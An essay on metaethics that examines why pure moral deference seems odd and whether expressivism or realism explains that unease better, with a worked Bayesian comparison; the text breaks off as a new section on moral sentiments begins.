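# Expressivism and the unease about pure moral deference

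## What pure moral deference is, and what expressivism says about moral judgment

Pure moral deference is adopting a moral judgment because somebody else holds it, when that person knows no more of the non-moral facts than you do and your own judgment is unimpaired. Many people find this strange, although they take most of what they know about geography, medicine or the news on trust. Philosophers disagree about why it seems strange. One proposal draws on expressivism, the theory that a moral judgment is an attitude, something like disapproval, and so differs in kind from a belief about where a building stands.

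Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, introduces the subject with an example. You are on your way to a boxing match but don't know where the stadium is. You meet a friend who tells you it is on 21st street, and you take her to be reliable and head there. She then asks what you are going to see, and when you tell her, she says that watching boxing is morally wrong. You take her to be reliable about that too, and you turn back. There is nothing wrong with relying on her for the address, but turning back solely because she said watching boxing is wrong seems off, and it is not obvious that her being right would change this.

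### Pure and direct deference

The story needs to be more specific before it can test anything, because people often rely on one another in forming moral views, and most of this reliance bothers nobody. Someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong can take a farmer's word on how the animals live and die. Someone who wonders about capital punishment can take a criminologist's word on whether it deters murder and how many condemned prisoners later turn out to be innocent. In both cases, the person relies on someone else for the facts but draws the moral conclusion alone.

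Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, sets three conditions for pure moral deference. You judge a moral claim true on the grounds that someone else judges it true, you do not think she is better informed about the relevant empirical facts, and you have no reason to think your own mind is impaired, for example by drink or lack of sleep. If either of the last two conditions fails, the deference is impure.

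Hyun illustrates each failure. Suppose you want to know which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities, but you know little about who did what. A friend whose moral sensibilities resemble yours has studied the history closely, and you accept his answer. Although "worst" is a moral word, you are relying on his knowledge of history. Or suppose you offend a friend with a joke in a bar and are too drunk to think clearly about whether you owe an apology. You ask the designated driver, who says that you do, and you believe him. People who dislike pure moral deference report that neither case troubles them much. Hyun passes on one suggestion about the bar case, that you are really deferring to your own sober self and the driver is only a stand-in.

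A third case from Hyun fits the definition less easily. A four-year-old tries to steal her little sister's toy, her father tells her that stealing is wrong, and she believes it because he said so. Almost nobody minds. Hyun counts this as a special kind of impaired deference because a young child's faculties are still developing, but a healthy child may not be impaired in anything like the way a drunk person is. Still, the reaction to the case is about as firm as any in this literature, so it would count against an explanation of the unease if that explanation implied that the child's deference was objectionable.

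Fletcher draws the line between pure and impure slightly differently, by the content of what the speaker tells you. On his account, "stealing is wrong" is pure, while "capital punishment is wrong because it fails to deter" is impure because it also gives a factual ground for the verdict. He also distinguishes direct reliance on someone's word, where it is the sole basis of your judgment, from indirect reliance, where it is only part of the basis. Hyun's definition does not include this distinction.

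The addition matters because you can use even a bare moral verdict indirectly. You may already be fairly confident that capital punishment is wrong and treat a friend's agreement as corroboration. (Fletcher admits that he is unsure what to say about someone whose confidence merely goes up a little on hearing it.) In Fletcher's fish example, you and a friend both accept that if fish feel pain when people catch or kill them, then eating them is wrong. She is an expert on which creatures feel pain, and you are not. When she says only "eating fish is wrong," you infer that fish feel pain, and then use the conditional you already accepted to conclude for yourself that eating them is wrong. Hyun's second condition already excludes the fish example, since you take your friend to know more than you do, but it arguably doesn't exclude the corroboration case. Clear cases therefore have to be both pure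 and direct.

Cases of pure moral deference are hard to find. Adults already accept many conditionals linking facts to moral verdicts, and they tend to seek advice from people who share them. If you know that your adviser is a clear-headed utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, then when she says "don't do it", she is in effect reporting that doing it would leave less pleasure in the world. Fletcher jokes that one can defer purely and directly to Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who denies that morality rests on general principles, but not to the utilitarian Peter Singer.

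The same point applies to much of what looks like wholesale moral deference in religious communities. Fletcher does not deny that believers have long deferred to their clergy. But a believer with a dilemma often knows the relevant considerations and wants help weighing them. And where a community holds that right acts are the ones God commands, the believer takes the priest's verdict as information about God's will and draws the moral conclusion using her own premise that what God commands is right. This explains many religious cases, though perhaps not all, since someone who asks which of two duties is weightier and simply accepts the answer does seem to be deferring on a moral question.

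Philip Nickel, another writer on moral testimony, gave this example in 2001. A friend asks you for a loan to pay his rent. You suspect that the money would let him avoid a crisis in which he might face his addiction to heroin and alcohol. You cannot decide, so you ask your mother, and she says you should tell him that he will get the loan once he has his life together. Nickel meant the example to show what is troubling about moral deference. Fletcher finds nothing troubling in it. He argues persuasively that you know your mother cares about the same things you do, so her verdict is good evidence of what she thinks the money would do to your friend's chances of overcoming his addiction.

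Fletcher therefore uses two cases designed to exclude these possibilities. In *Isolated Moral Testimony*, you ask someone about her weekend, and she says "my cousin did something immoral" before an interruption cuts her off. You know nothing about the cousin, and too little about her moral theory to work out what he did. You judge that he did something wrong solely because she said so. In *Change of Mind*, borrowed from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, you have all the non-moral information about the death penalty that your friend has, and no special reason to think your judgment is impaired. After careful thought, the death penalty seems permissible to you, or you remain undecided. You then judge that it is impermissible solely because your friend tells you so.

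Both cases have complications. Many people would readily accept the remark about the cousin, but they would probably also suppose that he had lied to someone or cheated on his wife, and they would then be using the remark as evidence about what he did. It would be odd to condemn him without supposing anything about what he did. In *Change of Mind*, some of the oddness may come from giving up a considered view because one other person with the same information disagrees, which would also look hasty in a dispute about the causes of a war. The version in which you start out undecided avoids that complication, so it is the better test.

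### What there is to explain

Writers on the subject have often failed to distinguish three claims that need different kinds of support. The weakest is that pure moral deference seems odd or wrong to many people. This unease is a psychological fact, and would be one even if the reaction were a prejudice. Hills (2013) reports in *Moral Testimony* that trusting moral testimony seems "odd, perhaps even wrong" to some people, and Fletcher points to how the deferrer sounds. "The stadium is on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a perfectly good answer, but "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout way of telling people what Ruth thinks.

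Most of this evidence is philosophers' reports of their own reactions, which vary. Hyun has talked about moral deference with philosophers and others over five years and finds that many do not share the discomfort. He also cites McGrath's speculation that the discomfort may be common only in the relatively secular West. So it is safer to say that many people feel it than that everyone does.

The asymmetry is the claim that moral deference seems more problematic than deference on most factual matters. Knutzen illustrates it in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* with arctic foxes in Kamchatka. Nobody will think less of you for relying on a friend to learn how far the foxes range and what colour their coats turn. But if she tells you that hunting them to extinction would be wrong, and you believe it on her word alone, something seems at least a little troubling. Knutzen thinks the contrast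 grows sharper with time. There is nothing wrong with still citing that friend twenty years later as your source on the foxes' mating habits, but if you still have only her word that exterminating them is wrong, you have left a moral question unexamined all that time.

The comparison is with *most* factual matters because some factual deference is odd too. It would be odd to believe on a friend's word that you are bored, presumably because you have better access to your boredom than she has. Fletcher separates the asymmetry from the unease for a related reason. If deference in some other domain seems odd in the same way as moral deference, the right explanation may not be specific to morality.

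A separate claim is that pure moral deference really is wrong or defective. Pessimists about moral testimony hold that something is generally wrong with relying on it, and optimists deny this. A pessimist need not think that deferring is always a mistake. Knutzen holds that there is a standing presumption against it which good reasons can override, so a person may be right to defer and still have some reason to regret it. Hyun keeps to the psychological claim and notes that other philosophers try to explain the defect itself. This choice affects what a theory of moral judgment could contribute. If people balk at moral deference because attitudes are hard to borrow, that would explain the unease but leave open whether borrowing an attitude would be wrong for someone who managed it.

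Fletcher further divides pessimists into two groups, following the philosopher Robert Hopkins. *Unavailability* pessimists think that moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available to the hearer. *Unusability* pessimists think that it may well do so, but that using this knowledge is unacceptable. Roughly similarly, a prosecution may fail because nobody found a key letter, or because the police found it in an illegal search and the judge will not admit it. In *Change of Mind*, the unavailability pessimist says that you do not come to know that the death penalty is wrong, even if your friend knows it. The unusability pessimist can grant that you know it, but holds that some norm still forbids you to base your judgment on your friend's testimony.

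According to Fletcher, Hopkins rejects the natural reading of this split, on which one side thinks the problem is about knowledge and the other thinks it is about ethics. Explanations that start from the nature of moral judgment have usually placed the problem on the unavailability side, and the reason depends on what the competing theories take a moral judgment to be.

### "Stealing is wrong" under five descriptions

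Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. It leaves open which moral judgments to accept. Two people can agree that stealing is wrong but disagree about what kind of judgment they are making.

Hyun defines moral realism as three theses: moral judgments are beliefs that represent the world as being a certain way, some of them are true, and the true ones are objectively true, meaning that their truth does not consist in anyone's attitudes or reactions. He explains objectivity by contrasting being funny with being square. Part of what it is for a joke to be funny is that people are disposed to laugh at it, whereas a tile would be square whatever anyone felt about it. On a realist reading, "stealing is wrong" expresses a belief about stealing, and the belief is true because stealing has a feature it would have whether or not anyone minded.

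Other views accept only part of the package. Error theorists agree that the sentence expresses a belief about a moral fact, but they think there are no such facts, so the belief is never true. Simple subjectivists take the sentence to report that the speaker disapproves of stealing, so it is true whenever she does. All of these views are forms of cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs. Realists think there are moral facts to be learned, and it would be natural for some people to know more of them than others. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, McGrath (2011) challenges realists to explain why deference about moral facts should then feel so different from deference about streets.

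Noncognitivists reject the starting point. They hold that a moral judgment is a conative attitude, a desire-like state such as wanting, approving or resenting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes the usual way to distinguish such attitudes from beliefs, which is by their "direction of fit". If there is no milk in the fridge, your belief that there is some should change, but your desire for some to be there is not mistaken, and the fridge's contents should change to fit it.

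A. J. Ayer gave an early and blunt version of expressivism in 1936. Schroeder (2008), in *The Moral Truth*, reconstructs it by comparing "stealing money is wrong" with the bare phrase "stealing money". On Ayer's account, "wrong" adds nothing to what the speaker describes. It functions like a special tone of voice or unusually thick exclamation marks. The phrase "stealing money" is neither true nor false because it is not a complete thought, so on this account "stealing money is wrong" cannot be true or false either.

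Expressivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, since both involve the speaker's disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes them by comparing two ways to express dislike of a play. You can say that you dislike it, which describes your state of mind and could be a lie, or you can boo, which describes nothing. Ayer thought moral talk was like booing.

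Ayer's account has awkward consequences for ordinary moral talk. People call moral claims true or false and use them as premises in arguments. An argument is valid only if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, which is hard to make sense of when the premises cannot be true. Some early noncognitivists accepted consequences of this kind. Rudolf Carnap took "killing is evil" to mean no more than "do not kill", and inferred that moral knowledge and moral error are impossible.

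Later noncognitivists found a way to call moral claims true. According to minimalism about truth, which Schroeder calls deflationism, calling a claim true adds nothing beyond asserting it. Saying "it is true that stealing is wrong" is just a way of agreeing that stealing is wrong. Anyone who thinks that stealing is wrong should therefore be willing to call that claim true, whatever kind of mental state thinking so turns out to be. Schroeder compares this move to a dispute in theology. Malebranche held that God is the immediate cause of everything that happens. One can reject this by denying that God exists, or by believing in a God who does less. Minimalists in ethics likewise accept that moral truth exists but deny that it explains what moral sentences mean.

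An obvious worry is that this makes it too easy for a sentence to count as true, since "Boo, stealing!" also expresses disapproval and nobody would call it true. Schroeder thinks the best answer is Allan Gibbard's, that a sentence can be true or false only if it expresses a state of mind with which someone could disagree. If you intend that you and your friend go to the symphony tonight, and your friend intends that you both go to the cinema, you disagree about what to do, though neither of you need have a false belief. Gibbard thinks people can disagree with disapproval of stealing in the same way, whereas nobody can disagree with a headache. This matters for deference because if one person can disagree with another's disapproval, she can presumably also agree with it, and nothing so far prevents her from agreeing because she trusts him.

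Gibbard's answer belongs to expressivism, the modern form of noncognitivism. Expressivists explain the meaning of a sentence by the state of mind it expresses. "Grass is green" expresses the belief that grass is green, while "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. Schroeder stresses that this disapproval is an attitude only towards stealing. The speaker doesn't also have wrongness in mind, and the word "wrong" determines which kind of attitude she has. Simon Blackburn, the other leading expressivist, also works with familiar attitudes like disapproval.

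Gibbard has proposed two more elaborate candidates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In his 1990 book, a moral judgment expresses acceptance of norms. To think that stealing is wrong is, roughly, to accept norms under which it makes sense for the thief to feel guilty and for others to resent him. In his 2003 book, the attitude is closer to an intention. To think that stealing is wrong is, roughly, to have a plan that rules out stealing, including in situations you will never be in, such as other people's. Formally, Gibbard pairs complete descriptions of the world with complete plans for acting in it, and represents a judgment by the pairs it excludes. The judgment that stealing is wrong excludes every pair whose plan permits a theft. People adopt plans on advice fairly often, but it is less clear that they can start to resent someone on advice, so the choice of attitude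 could affect what expressivism implies about deference.

Van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, says that today's expressivists have developed Ayer's kind of theory and mostly aim to vindicate everyday moral practice. Blackburn calls this project quasi-realism. The quasi-realist starts from attitudes alone and tries to earn the right to speak of moral truth, knowledge and error. This includes showing that "stealing is wrong" and "if stealing is wrong, embezzlement is wrong" together support "embezzlement is wrong". Köhler argues that the label "quasi-realism" covers two projects, one about the nature of moral judgment and another that is itself a normative view. The main consequence for the debate about deference is that a quasi-realist will agree with the realist that stealing is wrong, that this is true, and that many people know it. Fletcher observes that few contemporary noncognitivists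 deny that there is moral knowledge.

Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, notes that expressivists who accept minimalism can agree with much of what cognitivists say, which makes the two views harder to distinguish. They still differ in how they explain what it is to think that stealing is wrong. Realists hold that to think this is to represent a fact about stealing, and that any disapproval you feel is separate. Quasi-realists start their explanation with the disapproval, and hold that people who share and dispute such attitudes have good reason to talk of truth and knowledge.

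That difference makes the expressivist explanation of the unease appealing. According to its defenders, to judge that boxing is wrong is to have an attitude of your own towards boxing. You can learn from your friend's remark that she has this attitude, but trusting her does not give it to you. Fletcher's version of the explanation rests on how hard it is to form moral sentiments on someone's say-so. Critics answer that expressivism does not explain the unease. Some argue that the explanation would rule out too much and make sensible moral deference hard to explain. Others trace the unease to a first-order norm, roughly that adults should think moral questions through for themselves, which a realist can accept as readily as an expressivist.

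## The argument from the unease to noncognitivism

One route to the expressivist explanation starts from a problem for moral realists. Sarah McGrath set it out in a 2009 paper, "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference", developed it in 2011, and returned to moral expertise in her 2019 book *Moral Knowledge*. As Hyun retells her reasoning, people are content to rely on tax advisers and weather forecasters because some people are more reliable than others about tax and the weather. Realists think there are moral facts too, which are, in McGrath's words, "neither trivial nor completely unknowable", and nobody is automatically the best judge of whether her own moral claims are true. It would be surprising if everyone were equally good at discovering such facts. So if realism is true, some people should be more reliable than others about right and wrong, and deferring to them should seem as ordinary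 as deferring to a tax adviser.

But pure moral deference doesn't seem ordinary. McGrath gives an example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A physicist tells you that there is really no up or down. It looks to you as if there is, but you defer to her because she understands these things better than you do. Then you fall asleep in a lecture by Peter Singer and wake in time to hear him say that you owe distant strangers as much as you owe the people close to you. You missed the argument, but you believe the conclusion. When somebody asks why you think you owe your own children no more than anyone else's, you answer that your philosopher said so. Singer has probably thought about this for much longer than you have, so it is puzzling that the answer sounds so bad.

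McGrath does not conclude that realism is false. She starts from the assumption that moral questions have correct answers, and she told Pierson and Gibert that people can gain knowledge and justified belief by deferring about morality, as they can on other subjects. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, she mainly wanted to show how formidable the puzzle is. She endorsed one reply as the most promising, though not as a definitive solution.

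### The puzzle as an argument

Antirealism covers every view that rejects moral realism, so it includes noncognitivism, simple subjectivism and error theory. Hyun turns the puzzle into an argument for antirealism with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pure moral deference seems problematic to many people.
2. Certain kinds of antirealism explain this well.
3. Realism does not explain it well.
4. If one of two competing theories explains a significant fact in their domain and the other doesn't, the fact counts significantly in favour of the first.
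5. So the unease counts significantly in favour of those kinds of antirealism over realism.

This is an inference to the best explanation. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira (2015) state the puzzle as a stricter argument. If realism is true, there are moral experts. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious. Moral deference does seem suspicious, so realism is false. The argument is invalid as stated, because something can seem suspicious without being so, just as flying seems dangerous to many people who know the accident figures. Hyun's version avoids this problem by treating the appearance itself as the evidence, so its conclusion is weaker.

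Davia and Palmira consider how a realist might deny that there are moral experts. Perhaps disputed moral questions are like the question of exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. There may be a sharp boundary, but nobody can find it, so nobody is an expert on where it lies. They reply that many moral questions are not like this. Torturing babies for fun, for example, is not a borderline case, and a realist has to allow that someone could get such questions right more often than someone else.

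Hyun calls his argument the *rebutting* version of the puzzle because it gives a reason to think that realism is false. He also describes an *undercutting* version, which only takes away a reason to think that realism is true. That reason comes from the philosopher David Brink, who argues that realism best explains how people think and talk about morality. They make moral claims in the form of assertions, refer to moral properties, and argue and deliberate as if there were right answers to find. The unease is also part of how people think about morality, so Brink's case is weaker if realism does not explain it.

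The undercutting version doesn't use the second premise, so even an antirealist with no explanation of her own could use it. By itself, it probably weakens the case for realism only modestly, since realism would still explain the other features on Brink's list. Hyun suggests that an antirealist could add features that realism explains badly, such as many people's inclination to say that in ethics "it's all relative".

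Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, raises a related difficulty for cognitivism, which is part of realism. She finds three claims plausible but hard to combine: moral judgments are beliefs, as cognitivism holds; beliefs should respond to evidence, including the word of a reliable speaker; and people who can make up their own minds about a moral question should not settle it by trusting someone's bare verdict.

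Hills gives the example of a discussion about tax. Someone says that an extra 1% on sales tax would raise a certain number of millions for the government. You might check that she knows the subject, and if she does, you should believe her. Then she says that raising sales tax is morally wrong. It would be odd to check her moral credentials and then believe her about that too. Hills, following a remark by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, thinks it is better to ask for the speaker's reasons and assess them yourself.

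Hills asks whether weak evidence could account for the difference. If there were no good evidence for any moral judgment, people should ignore moral arguments and thought experiments too, but it seems right to respond to those. Other people's moral judgments are often unreliable, but not always, and it is implausible that they are generally much worse than one's own. One's other evidence doesn't always outweigh what a speaker says, because many moral questions have no obvious answer. Hills concludes that someone's say-so is "the wrong kind of reason" for a moral judgment, even when it would be a good reason for an ordinary belief. A noncognitivist could explain this by denying that moral judgments are beliefs.

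This challenge depends on a more disputed premise than Hyun's does. Optimists about moral testimony can accept his first premise, which is only about how deference seems, but they reject Hills's third claim, which is about how people *should* form moral judgments. Even if she is right, the "should" may be moral, and a moral rule can limit the evidence people use without changing what kind of judgment they are making. For example, a juror ought to disregard a confession that the judge has excluded, but her view about who did it is still a belief. Hills doesn't abandon cognitivism either. She distinguishes narrow beliefs, which aim at knowledge, from a broader class of states that represent the world. Moral judgments could belong to the broader class and aim at understanding why things are right or wrong.

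### No truth to acquire, no knowledge to pass on

The simplest noncognitivist explanation of the unease, which Hyun calls the No-Truth Account, uses Ayer's claim that moral judgments are neither true nor false. People defer in order to acquire true judgments, as when they ask a forecaster about tomorrow's weather. If no moral judgment is true, moral deference can't achieve this and is always pointless. People recognise this, perhaps only dimly, and it makes them uncomfortable.

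A similar explanation, a form of unavailability pessimism, appeals to knowledge instead of truth. If Carnap was right that moral knowledge is impossible, then your friend doesn't know that watching boxing is wrong, so she can't pass that knowledge on to you. Fletcher notes that one can also read Bernard Williams as arguing in the opposite direction. If there were ethical knowledge, there would be ethical experts to whom one could defer. Williams found the idea of such experts absurd, and on this reading he took that as a reason to doubt that there is ethical knowledge.

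Hyun objects that the No-Truth Account predicts too much unease. If moral judgments are never true, it is just as pointless to defer while drunk, at the age of four, or about which Nazi official was worst. Yet people mind these cases much less, if at all.

An emotivist like Ayer has a partial reply. You can learn something about what a Nazi official did from a historian's verdict on him, and that ordinary fact can change how you feel about him. You may learn from the designated driver's verdict how you will feel about your joke in the morning. The four-year-old's deference is harder to explain. An emotivist could say that her father is training her feelings rather than informing her of anything, which sounds right about much moral upbringing. But if deference can have a point without yielding truths, then the No-Truth Account's first premise is false, and it is no longer clear why an adult's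 deference should be pointless.

A more general problem is that most present-day expressivists accept that moral judgments can be true. Suppose such an expressivist comes to disapprove of watching boxing, and so counts it as true that watching boxing is wrong. If Ruth already thought so last year and the expressivist did not, the expressivist will say that Ruth was right and that she herself was mistaken. She may look back over several such disagreements and find that Ruth was right in most of them. She will then think Ruth is more reliable than she is about right and wrong, at least on some questions. That puts her in the same position as the realist, so if the realist should be surprised that deferring to Ruth seems odd, she should be too.

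The explanation from knowledge fails in the same way. A quasi-realist will say that Ruth knew that boxing was wrong. The quasi-realist may think that Ruth can't pass this knowledge on by telling people, but would need a separate reason for thinking so.

Davia and Palmira argue that the puzzle arises for any view on which the answers to moral questions don't depend on whom you ask. They apply it to Christine Korsgaard, who rejects the realist's independent moral facts but thinks that anyone who acts at all must accept Kant's categorical imperative. They leave open whether it also arises for Allan Gibbard's expressivism. Gibbard seems not to object to deference. He wrote in 1990 that, when conditions are right, the fact that someone else finds a norm independently credible must count in favour of accepting it oneself.

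McGrath has a further doubt, which also applies to the crude theories. She told Pierson and Gibert that if we are trying to explain people's reactions, it matters how they think of morality, and they may never have heard of the true metaethical theory. Deferring about whether to cheer for the Yankees would be bizarre, and this is easy to explain because everyone knows that cheering for a team doesn't state a fact. But hardly anyone thinks of "abortion is wrong" in that way. People who believe it try to change the law, as they would if they thought they were right about something. Ayer's theory could therefore be true and still not explain why deference seems odd to people who would be astonished to learn of the theory. Hyun builds this point into a dilemma for anyone who uses the unease against realism. An expressivist would do better with an explanation that doesn't depend on people's beliefs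 about metaethics, for example that the attitudes themselves are hard to acquire from someone else's word.

### How much the unease could count

It is more realistic to think of a theory as making the unease more or less likely, though the second and third premises of Hyun's argument make it sound as if a theory either explains the unease or doesn't. We can then compare theories using the standard rule for updating on evidence. The new odds of one theory against another are the odds before considering the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

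To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before thinking about deference you consider realism twice as likely as noncognitivism, so the odds for noncognitivism are 1 to 2. Suppose also that the probability of finding the unease is 0.8 if noncognitivism is true and 0.4 if realism is true. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.4, or 2, which turns odds of 1 to 2 into even odds. If these are the only two possible theories, the probability of noncognitivism rises from one third to one half, which is a large increase for a single observation about how people react to advice.

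This result depends heavily on the 0.4 probability of the unease given realism. If realists can find reasons to expect the unease and raise that figure to 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The odds are then 4 to 7, and the probability of noncognitivism rises from 33% to about 36%.

The 0.8 is questionable too, because it is an average over different kinds of noncognitivism. Suppose a quarter of your confidence in noncognitivism goes to emotivism, which gives the unease a probability of 0.8, and the other three quarters go to quasi-realist views, which give it a probability of 0.4, the same as realism does. The average is then 0.5.

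| Unease expected if noncognitivism is true | Unease expected if realism is true | Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds | Probability of noncognitivism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 4 to 7 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 5 to 8 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 5 to 14 | 26% |

In the last row the unease counts slightly in favour of realism. In the third row, it shifts confidence within noncognitivism towards emotivism, from 25% to 40%, because emotivism made the unease more likely. So an argument that supports noncognitivism in this way mostly supports emotivism, which almost nobody defends any more. Quasi-realists would have to raise their own figure by explaining the unease in a way that is compatible with moral truth and knowledge.

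Comparing only two theories also leaves out subjectivism, which explains the unease rather well. If "boxing is wrong" means that the speaker disapproves of boxing, then asking a friend whether it is wrong is odd in the same way as asking her whether you are bored. Hyun replies with a case about somebody else's claim. You overhear Jake say that eating meat is wrong, and you ask Jill whether what he said is true. She says yes, and you believe her without thinking it through. Hyun assumes that this seems as odd as ordinary moral deference. But according to subjectivism, you have only asked Jill whether Jake disapproves of eating meat, which isn't odd. I would give subjectivism only a little more weight on this basis, but some of that weight would come from noncognitivism.

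### What realists can say about the unease

A realist who wants to raise the 0.4 has to find something about moral deference that would bother people even if there were moral facts to learn. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. According to *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* (Lewis 2019), one of Sliwa's proposals is that people are uneasy about deferring on controversial questions, and moral questions are often controversial. When equally well-informed people disagree, it seems rash to pick one and believe her.

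If this is right, deference on disputed factual questions should cause unease too, while deference on settled moral questions should not. The first prediction seems right. Davia and Palmira imagine Dave deferring to Dana about whether capital punishment deters crime, and about whether God exists. They agree that both cases seem suspicious, though they suspect this is partly because people's political and religious views are close to their sense of who they are.

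They test the second prediction by having Dave defer to Dana about whether torturing babies is wrong. Nobody disputes that it is, but his deference still seems suspicious. This isn't a very good test, because it would be alarming for Dave even to need to ask. Lewis makes this point about similar cases, such as asking whether one must save a drowning child when doing so would ruin an expensive suit. He looks instead for moral claims that are neither obvious nor controversial among people who have thought about them. He suspects that the vast majority of moral philosophers think birth control, gambling and research on human embryonic stem cells are normally permissible, and he thinks it would still be troubling to believe this entirely on their word.

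That is a better objection, but Sliwa has a possible answer. These questions are still controversial among the public, and a person who hasn't made up her mind may not know that she should listen to the philosophers and ignore everybody else. Lewis says that the same is true of evolution, which evangelical Christians dispute, and nobody minds deferring to biologists about that. So the objection depends on whether moral philosophers are experts on moral questions in the way that biologists are experts on evolution, which many people would doubt.

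Lewis has another objection that seems to me to fail. Peter reads a philosophy book and comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because he follows the argument and finds it compelling. The question is controversial, yet nothing is wrong here, so Lewis infers that controversy can't be the source of the trouble. But controversy is a reason to be careful about whose word you take, and Peter hasn't taken anyone's word. The same would be true of someone persuaded by the argument of a book about the causes of the First World War.

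McGrath herself proposed in 2009 that the unease arises because moral experts are hard to identify. You can check a weather app by going outside. Lewis adds that you can see whether a tailor's suit fits and whether a doctor's patient has recovered. But there is no obvious way to look at an action and see whether your moral adviser was right about it. On this explanation, there could be moral experts, and deferring to them would be fine in principle. People are uneasy because they realise, at least implicitly, that they can't tell who the experts are.

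The unease should then fade when the adviser has a good record. Lewis tests this with the case of Andy, who wants to know whether euthanasia is permissible. A moral philosopher called Susan has given him her opinion on many actions in the past, and each time he investigated for himself and eventually agreed with her. This time he simply believes her. Lewis thinks that Andy gains moral knowledge but that his deference is still troubling.

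The example is strong, though Andy's check on Susan is less independent than it looks. Whether it rains doesn't depend on what people believe about the forecast, but Andy has compared Susan's moral judgment only with his own. If they grew up with the same prejudices, they would agree just as often. A defender of McGrath's proposal could say that some unease remains because some doubt about Susan remains. Even so, I would expect Andy's long record of agreement with her to remove most of the unease, and by Lewis's account it doesn't.

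Lewis also points out that ordinary people can't check the work of leading mathematicians and scientists, but defer to them without qualms. They rely on degrees, university posts and peer-reviewed publications, and moral philosophers have all of these. I don't think the comparison quite works. Moral philosophers with doctorates disagree about eating meat, whereas mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a theorem has a proof. A doctorate in moral philosophy shows that someone knows the arguments well, but it is much weaker evidence that her conclusions are right. Lewis is more convincing when he says that people have always found friends, relatives, clergy and advice columnists whose moral judgment they trust. Trusting them would be irresponsible if it were nearly impossible to identify a good adviser.

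Davia and Palmira draw a third explanation from the definition of pure moral deference. They argue that only pairs of *epistemic peers* meet its conditions. On the definition they take from Thomas Kelly, peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question, and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. It is odd to defer completely to a peer about anything. McGrath's own examples of odd factual deference fit this well. It would be strange for one of two people looking out of the same window to take the other's word about the weather, or for one of two equally good mathematicians to simply adopt the other's answer.

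Philosophers disagree about how to respond when a peer disagrees with you, but none of the main answers recommends complete deference. Some say you may keep your opinion. Others say you should suspend judgment or split the difference. If you are 30% confident that the death penalty is wrong and your friend is 90% confident, splitting the difference takes you to 60%. Deferring completely would mean going to 90% and ignoring your own thinking, although it is as good as hers.

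The weak point is the claim that pure cases always involve peers. Lewis replies that the conditions rule out a person whose judgment is impaired, but not an adviser whose judgment is better. A sober, well-rested chess player who knows the rules and sees the whole board may still do well to trust a grandmaster. Likewise, someone could be better than you at weighing moral considerations even though you know all the same facts and your judgment is unimpaired.

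Davia and Palmira argue against this by asking what the adviser could have that you lack. If the adviser has access to special moral facts, then there are moral facts, and the antirealist has given up her position. If the adviser has different attitudes, and the answers to moral questions depend on them, then the antirealist has assumed what she set out to prove. But the antirealist can grant special moral facts for the sake of argument without believing in them. She is asking what the world would be like if realism were true, and in such a world some people might well be better at detecting those facts.

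For the same reason the explanation suits some realists more than others. Realists who think that moral facts reduce to non-moral ones can say that two people with all the same non-moral information have all the same evidence. Realists who believe in irreducible moral facts can't say this without further assumptions about how people come to know them, as Davia and Palmira acknowledge. The explanation also has trouble with Fletcher's case of the cousin who "did something immoral". The speaker knows what her cousin did and you have no idea, so the two of you are plainly not peers on the question. (By Hyun's definition the case isn't pure, but the oddness still needs explaining.)

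A realist doesn't have to choose one of these explanations. Hyun distinguishes *unified* explanations, on which every case that bothers people has the same flaw, from *disjunctive* ones, on which every case has a flaw but the flaw can vary. Other things being equal, he would prefer a unified explanation. But because philosophers have found so many plausible flaws in moral deference, he thinks people are probably reacting to several things. Sometimes the question is controversial, sometimes nobody can tell whether the adviser is any good, and sometimes she is no better placed to answer than the person who asks.

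Lewis thinks that explanations of this kind fail even in combination. To see why, suppose we change his example so that Andy asks Susan about birth control instead of euthanasia, moral philosophers largely agree about it, and Susan is better than Andy at moral reasoning. Her record is as good as before. None of the three explanations has much force here, but it still seems a little odd for Andy to believe that birth control is permissible just because Susan said so. This seems less odd to me than the boxing case, which suggests that controversy and doubts about the adviser caused some of the oddness there. Realists can try to explain the rest by appealing to the value of moral understanding or virtue.

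On balance, a figure of 0.7 for realism does not seem too generous. Controversy and the difficulty of identifying experts would make people wary of moral deference whatever moral judgments are, so they raise both the realist's and the noncognitivist's figures and bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1. To get more support from the unease, a noncognitivist has to explain cases like Andy's question about birth control without denying that Susan knows the answer.

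## Whether an attitude can be taken up on someone's word

Suppose Ruth knows that watching boxing is wrong. You may still be unable to come to think so on her word. If thinking it wrong consists in a feeling such as blame or resentment, hearing that it is wrong may not give you that feeling. Fletcher offers noncognitivists this explanation of the unease as an improvement on the one that denies moral knowledge. Because the obstacle lies in the hearer, a quasi-realist can accept the explanation and still say that Ruth knows watching boxing is wrong.

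Fletcher calls the feelings moral sentiments, and he states his claim about them in two strengths:

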